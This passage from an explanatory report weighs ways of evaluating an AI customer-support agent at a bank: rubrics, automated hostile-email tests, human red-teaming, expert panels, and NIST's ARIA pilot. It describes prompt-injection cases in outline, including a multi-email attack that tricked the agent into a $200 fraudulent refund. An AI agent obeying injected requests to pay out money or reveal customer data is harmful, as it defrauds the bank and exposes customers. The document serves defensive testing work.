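A rubric is the best choice for ranking fixes, because a bank may have hundreds of weaknesses and can't hire specialists to attack each one. Scoring errors also matter less than they do in other uses, because if an analyst scores a flaw half a point too high, the bank fixes it slightly early.

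When the bank is buying a product, public ratings can help it make a shortlist. It should then run the same automated tests on each candidate with its own instructions and tools, because the products may rank differently in that setup. At $1,000 per candidate, the computing for testing three products costs less than a few days of a specialist's time.

Red-teaming is strongest for deciding whether to approve a release, because one successful attack may be reason enough to delay. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how common the failure would be in a bad system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that one result can shift belief on a fixed testing budget. Suppose a bad agent pays out on 3% of hostile emails and a good one on 0.1%. A run of 300 emails with no payout is about 6,900 times as likely from the good agent,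 so it is strong evidence that the agent is good. A payout on one email, considered alone, is only 30 times as likely from the bad agent.

Testing gives much weaker evidence about a rare disaster, such as an email that makes the agent reveal the whole customer database. If the bad agent does this once in 100,000 emails and the good one once in 10 million, 300 clean emails are only 1.003 times as likely with the good agent as with the bad one. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. To guard against such a leak, the bank should make sure the agent has no access to the full database, which an analyst with a rubric can check in minutes.

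**Informing the public.** A panel suits broad questions about a company, such as whether it keeps its promises, because attacking a model can't test this. An automated test with public methods is better for a narrower question, such as how easily a model can be jailbroken.

### A $30,000 plan for the support agent

Suppose the bank has $30,000 to spend on deciding whether to release its agent. The plan below assumes that staff time costs $100 an hour, outside specialists charge $150 an hour, and each test email costs 50 cents in computing. The staff rate and the hours in the plan are guesses. The specialists' rate is close to the $140 an hour from the simulated bank, and the computing price is within the range that *Risky-Bench* implies.

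| Item | First agent | Similar second agent | Quarterly repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, fake accounts and payment script | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Rubric | $2,400 | $2,400 | $400 |
| Automated tests | $3,300 | $3,300 | $1,800 |
| Human red team | $9,000 | $9,000 | $2,400 |
| Expert panel | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Reserve for retesting fixes | $3,300 | $3,300 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$30,000** | **$26,000** | **$4,600** |

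The total equals 150 fraudulent refunds of $200. If the bank expects to lose less than that and the agent can't reveal customers' details, the bank would do better to cut the refund limit to $20 and run a smaller test.

**Rubric.** Two analysts each spend 12 hours checking for 20 known controls, such as a daily limit and a block on refunds above $200 enforced by the payment system itself. They work separately and need to see each control operate, because a written policy doesn't prove that anyone enforces it. The rubric comes first so the bank can fix obvious gaps before it pays specialists to find them.

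**Automated tests.** The bank writes 400 hostile emails, plus 100 honest ones to check whether the agent turns away real customers. It sends each email four times, and the 2,000 runs cost $1,000 in computing. A language model can draft all the emails if people review the drafts, as Choong and colleagues did at every stage of writing their financial scenarios.

The bank can borrow from existing tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's simulated bank, where software checks the accounts after each attack to see whether money moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as an ordinary request from its user, which is worth copying. If the agent can't issue a certain refund even when a clerk asks for it, its failure to issue that refund to a thief isn't evidence that the agent is secure.

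The test emails need checking too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in test questions, at about 60 cents per question. At that price, checking 500 emails costs $300. The remaining $2,000 of the budget for automated tests pays for 20 hours of staff time to review the emails and read the agent's replies.

**Human red team.** Two specialists spend 30 hours each attacking the refund function, where a successful attack costs the bank money directly. They don't see the earlier results on the first day, so that those don't limit their ideas. After that they get every automated attack that worked. In the GPT-4-era experiment by Slack and colleagues, experts who had seen earlier successes did slightly better even on tasks that came without an example (52% success, compared with 46% for other experts). The groups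 were small, so this is only weak evidence for sharing results.

**Panel.** Two payment fraud specialists and two prompt injection specialists each spend eight hours on the evidence, which a member of staff spends 12 hours preparing. In Slack's experiment, 59% of the generalists' successful attacks needed an expert to judge how harmful they were. Likewise, the payment script already shows whether money moved, so the bank's panel decides how much each finding matters. It then recommends releasing the agent, releasing it with conditions, or waiting. Four people can't cover everything, so the bank's own lawyer answers questions about customers' rights.

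The quarterly repeat leaves out the panel. The bank should pay to reconvene it if the agent gains a new power or the red team finds something serious.

### When one attack moves money

Suppose the analysts find 19 of the 20 controls in place, and none of the 1,600 hostile runs gets a refund. On the third day, a specialist gets $200 by spreading a request over several emails. The bank shouldn't average these results, because the successful attack shows a real weakness even though the other 1,600 failed.

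The bank first checks the payment record to confirm that money moved. Then the specialist repeats the attack 50 times on fresh accounts. If it works 20 times, a thief who learns the method will succeed about 40% of the time, whatever the average rate was in the automated tests.

Next, the testers find out why the other methods missed the problem. Every automated attack was a single email, and the rubric covered only whether the agent screens each message, which it does, so the results don't contradict each other. The bank should add multi-email attacks to the automated tests and change the rubric to cover whether the agent screens whole conversations.

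The panel then estimates the possible loss. If the agent can pay out at most $1,000 a day in total and the fraud team would notice within three days, a thief could take about $3,000. If the $1,000 limit applies to each account separately, a thief with 100 accounts could take $100,000 in a day. The panel might accept the first risk for a trial period but should not accept the second. Having a clerk approve refunds on new accounts would be a sensible fix, since it works even if the agent is fooled. The specialists then use the reserve to repeat the attack and try variations on it.

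If the rubric shows that there is no daily limit, the bank should add one even if every attack fails, because it would reduce the damage when an attack eventually works. If the automated tests report many leaks of customer details that the specialists can't reproduce, a person should read the flagged replies, because the judge may be raising false alarms.

### NIST's pilot of three kinds of testing

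NIST has tried combining methods in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan a trip. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. For example, a spoiler represented private information.

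NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the results for three of the applications became scores. Annotators labelled the conversations, and the 51 red-teamers and 19 ordinary users filled in questionnaires. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. They averaged the answers within each kind of testing (using medians for some of the ordinary users' results), then took the highest of the three results as the overall score. The table uses figures from the pilot report, NIST (2025).

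| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. But in each row, a different kind of testing produced the highest score. If NIST had used only red-teamers, it would have missed most of the problems with the meal planner.

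Taking the maximum keeps a bad result visible, but it gives too much weight to unreliable tests, because a noisy score is more likely to be the highest by chance. The meal planner's 6.30 came from a script of eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that its high scores come from small samples.

The averaging at lower levels causes a different problem because it can understate serious failures. Red-teamers' conversations with the television guide scored 5.40 for broken rules, such as revealing a spoiler, but the red-team score was only 3.55 after averaging with items such as unnatural dialogue. If the bank averaged its scores this way, an agent's politeness could partly offset a stolen refund in its score.

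NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not for oversight or certification, so an ARIA score doesn't show that a system has passed or failed. The bank could still use the same approach. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for combining several tests into one assessment, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September.

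Red-teamers can also test the rubric. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that recruited from the 30 best red-teamers in the ARIA pilot. The recruits attacked office software and assessed how useful NIST's list of AI risks was for guiding red-teaming. The bank could ask its specialists which of the 20 controls made their attacks harder.

### Average or worst case?

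A second scheme shows how much the rule for combining results can matter. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public index built around the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The index covers 18 models and uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks.

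The score leaves out the original items because models may have seen them in training. It uses four altered versions of each item and a fifth version set in a realistic workplace. Readers can choose between the average over all versions and the worst case, which counts only a model's lowest score on each item. Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average, 72.3 and 72.4 out of 100. In the worst case, Qwen scores 49.3 and Llama 35.8, so Llama's behaviour depends much more on the wording of the request.

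Across the 18 models, scores are 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. Some of that drop may come from mistakes in the tests, because a judge that reads five responses to each item has five chances to wrongly mark a safe one as unsafe. The rewriting also changed what some items tested. A human rater thought that 83% of a sample still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the items on manipulation did. The worst case is useful for finding responses that a person should read, but it isn't a reliable failure rate.

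The index combines many tests, but they are all automated benchmarks, so it relies on a single method. An ARIA-style evaluation or the bank's plan is more likely to catch a problem that benchmarks miss.

### Does combining weak measures hide their faults?

Critics can object that a combined rating looks more reliable than the evidence justifies. Readers who see one grade based on four kinds of evidence may assume that all four support each other. In a survey by Emmerson and colleagues, 20 of 21 users said they understood what the index's score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

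Adding methods also helps less than it seems to when they share a blind spot. Suppose each of three methods misses 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of flaws. But suppose 20% of flaws fall outside a threat model that all three methods use, and each method separately misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but now all three miss

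$$0.20 + 0.80 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^3 \approx 20\%$$

The bank's plan could easily have this fault, because the same few employees might write the threat model, the rubric and the test emails. To avoid it, the specialists should write their own list of likely attacks before they read the bank's. The panel should get the logs as well as the scores, so it can notice what nobody tested.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three methods wrongly flags about 10% of sound agents, their errors are independent, and the bank investigates every alarm, it will investigate about 27% of sound agents. That is manageable for refunds, because the bank can settle the question in minutes by checking a payment record. It would be harder to manage for something like rudeness, where people may never agree on whether the alarm was false.

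The objection therefore holds for averages, but not for a report that keeps the results separate. The bank's managers could read: "Nineteen of the 20 controls are in place. None of the 1,600 automated attacks obtained a refund. Experts found one method of theft in 60 hours of testing, and it has now been fixed and retested. Three of the four panel members favour release." Managers can challenge each statement without affecting the others, and can ask why the fourth panel member disagreed.
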